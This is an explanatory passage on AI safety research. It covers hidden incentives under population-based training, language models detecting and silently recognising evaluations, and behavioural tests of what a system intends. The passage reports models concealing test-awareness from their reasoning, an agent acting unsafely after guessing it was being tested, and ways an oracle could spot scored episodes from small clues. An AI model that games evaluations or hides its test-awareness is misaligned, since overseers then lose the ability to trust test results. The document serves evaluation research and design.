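Whether a trained system acts to benefit later episodes depends partly on the learning procedure. For example, a procedure might scramble a network completely after a bad episode and leave it unchanged after a good one. Although each update depends on only one episode, the networks that last are those that do well in episode after episode, and one way to do that is to make later episodes easier. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, instead adjusts the network in whatever direction would have improved the score it has just received, so it tends to remove behaviour that sacrifices the present episode for a later one.

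Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this difference on very small learners. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the learner still doesn't learn that behaviour. Changing the learning procedure can *reveal* a hidden incentive without changing the reward.

One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

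| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by 0.5 now and lowers it by 1 in the next round. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its present reward, so it passes the test if it defects. In the other test, a program predicts two random numbers that are zero on average, so its best prediction is zero for both. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error, but makes the other number perfectly predictable in the next round.

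Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, although each learner's own training still ignored the future, because the copying step favoured learners that were now benefiting from their earlier sacrifices. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

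A third procedure failed without using a population. The researchers set a Q-learner to give no weight to future rewards, which should have made it defect, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Cooperating mostly earns 0 during periods when the agent mostly cooperates, and defecting mostly earns −0.5 during periods when it mostly defects. The agent gives these common cases too much weight when it estimates what each action earns, so cooperating can look about as good as defecting. Krueger and colleagues compare this to an agent reasoning that if it is cooperating now, it was probably cooperating last time too. A program with no concept of copies or decision theory can therefore behave like an evidential reasoner because of how it averages its experience.

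The same thing could happen to a bank oracle if a warning published yesterday makes the bank more likely to fail today. In a period when the oracle mostly answers "fail", the few answers that the coin selects will tend to be right, and a learner that compares average scores will rate "fail" as a good answer.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that its sacrifices benefited another learner. This restored nearly normal behaviour in both tests, although with ten learners and copying after every step, cooperation still reached 20%. The remedy did not work well in their simulated news recommender. There, population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further, but only once the recommender's accuracy exceeded 60%. A weak system may therefore pass a test that a stronger one trained in the same way would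 fail.

These were toy learners, and in the prisoner's dilemma the policy was a single adjustable number. In the MONA experiments, a related effect appeared in a language model when training credited early steps with later rewards. Designers should therefore examine every process that chooses between systems, including those carried out by people. A company that trains ten oracles and keeps the one with the best record last quarter has added a population-based step, even if each oracle's training was short-sighted.

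### Models that recognise tests

A random sample is informative about the other cases only if the system can't tell which cases are in it. Language models have become good at a related task, telling artificial tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

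This measures what models can do when asked. It doesn't show that they raise the question themselves or act on the answer. The real-use transcripts also came from public sources, so they may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Watching for models that mention being tested is not a reliable substitute. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. The rate at which they mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

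Donnelly and colleagues looked for signs of recognition inside a model instead. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, while keeping that judgment out of its visible reasoning. When told it belonged to a fictional family that uses the symbol, the model marked 99.7% of the questions in a well-known exam-style benchmark and 14.8% of a set of real conversations. It marked only 5.0% of the prompts in a benchmark of harmful requests, so it seems to have relied mainly on whether a prompt looked like an exam question. The researchers then tried three types of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none predicted the symbol reliably. For now, a designer can't rely on either a model's reasoning or its internal activity to reveal that it has recognized a test.

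The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite September 2025 work by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who did much the same with open models and found small effects at most.

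*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, tested models on hazardous tasks. In episodes with visible reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test 19% of the time when they gave a single reply and 6% of the time when they controlled the robot step by step. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This gap could arise even if suspicion did not change the model's behaviour, for instance if obvious hazards both raise suspicion and are easier to avoid. Suspicion also did not always lead to caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that a simulated test might call for a refusal, decided that it was probably expected to pour as instructed, and poured.

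All these studies compare artificial tests with real use, but when episodes are sampled at random from live use, the scored and unscored cases are both real. If the coin is flipped after the question arrives, and nothing else differs between the two groups, even a perfect detector of artificial tests would score 0.5, no better than chance, at picking out the scored episodes. The findings are therefore a reason to prefer random sampling to a separate set of test questions, and they are not evidence that random sampling with a hidden coin flip fails.

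They do show how attentive models can be to small clues, which matter when *p* is small. Suppose the oracle can detect some trace of the scoring process, such as a slower server, in 90% of scored episodes and 10% of the others. When it detects no trace, the chance that the episode is scored is only about 0.1%. The value of *v* at which "fail" becomes the better choice then falls from 0.0081 to 0.0009, and 90% of the answers that people read come from episodes like this.

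Tests of long tasks are harder to disguise than tests of single answers. If the coin toss hides the first of an agent's 20 steps, no real person or bank can respond to it, so the designers have to simulate the responses for the other 19, which makes the test artificial again. Letting the actions take effect avoids the simulation but removes the protection that erasure provides.

Reused real conversations can also contain traces of the model that wrote them. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the original model still affected how much the conversation looked like a test, even after they replaced up to nine messages. A designer can avoid this by sampling conversations from the system being tested.

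Random sampling also can't cover cases that don't occur in live use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for occur only in high-stakes tasks, for which people probably don't yet use models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect that it is being tested. Designers who want to know how an oracle would answer during a national banking crisis must either wait for one or invent one, and an oracle that has seen many invented crises may assume that a real one is invented too.

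### Testing what an answer is for

An observer can test what a system wants without asking it, by changing the situation and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues base a definition of intention on this idea. An agent intends an outcome if it would find another action just as good, provided that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. To test for an intention, the observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent still acts to bring it about. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utility, as long as the agent adapts optimally to every change and never changes its behaviour without a gain. The path criterion also applies to intention, since a diagram permits an intention to cause an outcome exactly when it admits an ICI on that variable.

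One example is an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it ran past and continued to the end, so it had not been running there only to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in varied places did change course. The first agent's training scores would not have revealed the problem.

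Ward and colleagues also tried the test on the language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model said to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests it had intended to get the user medical attention.

Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The model probably refused because the added sentence revealed what the text was about, or led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. A naive reading of the test would instead imply that the model had intended to teach the user to make the explosive.

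By this definition, the original oracle in the bank example does not intend the bank to fail, even though it has an ICI on the bank's fate. That oracle answers "fail" because people read every answer and every answer earns a score. If the bank's probability of failure were fixed at 0.95 whatever the oracle said, "survive" would score 0.05 and "fail" would still score 0.95, so the oracle would still answer "fail". It is scored on whether its answer matches the outcome, so fixing a high probability of failure only strengthens its incentive to give that answer.

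A more useful test varies how strongly people react to the oracle's answers. Suppose the designers tell the oracle that the government now guarantees every deposit, so depositors won't run whatever they read. The bank's chance of failure when nobody reads an answer is still 0.1, so an oracle that predicts the unread world should answer "survive" both times. An oracle that predicts as if people read erased answers, or as if a copy will echo its warning, will switch from "fail" to "survive". For the weaker bank, which fails with probability 0.6 when nobody reads an answer, the correct answer is "fail" both times. For either bank, a changed answer is the warning sign, because the correct answer doesn't depend on how readers react.

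The test can miss an oracle that values being read for its own sake, since such an oracle may answer "fail" with or without the guarantee. As in the explosives case, an unusual sentence about deposit guarantees may also change more than the one belief it targets, or make the question look like a test. Designers can avoid planting a sentence by comparing the oracle's erased answers about real banks with similar finances, some with insured deposits and some without.
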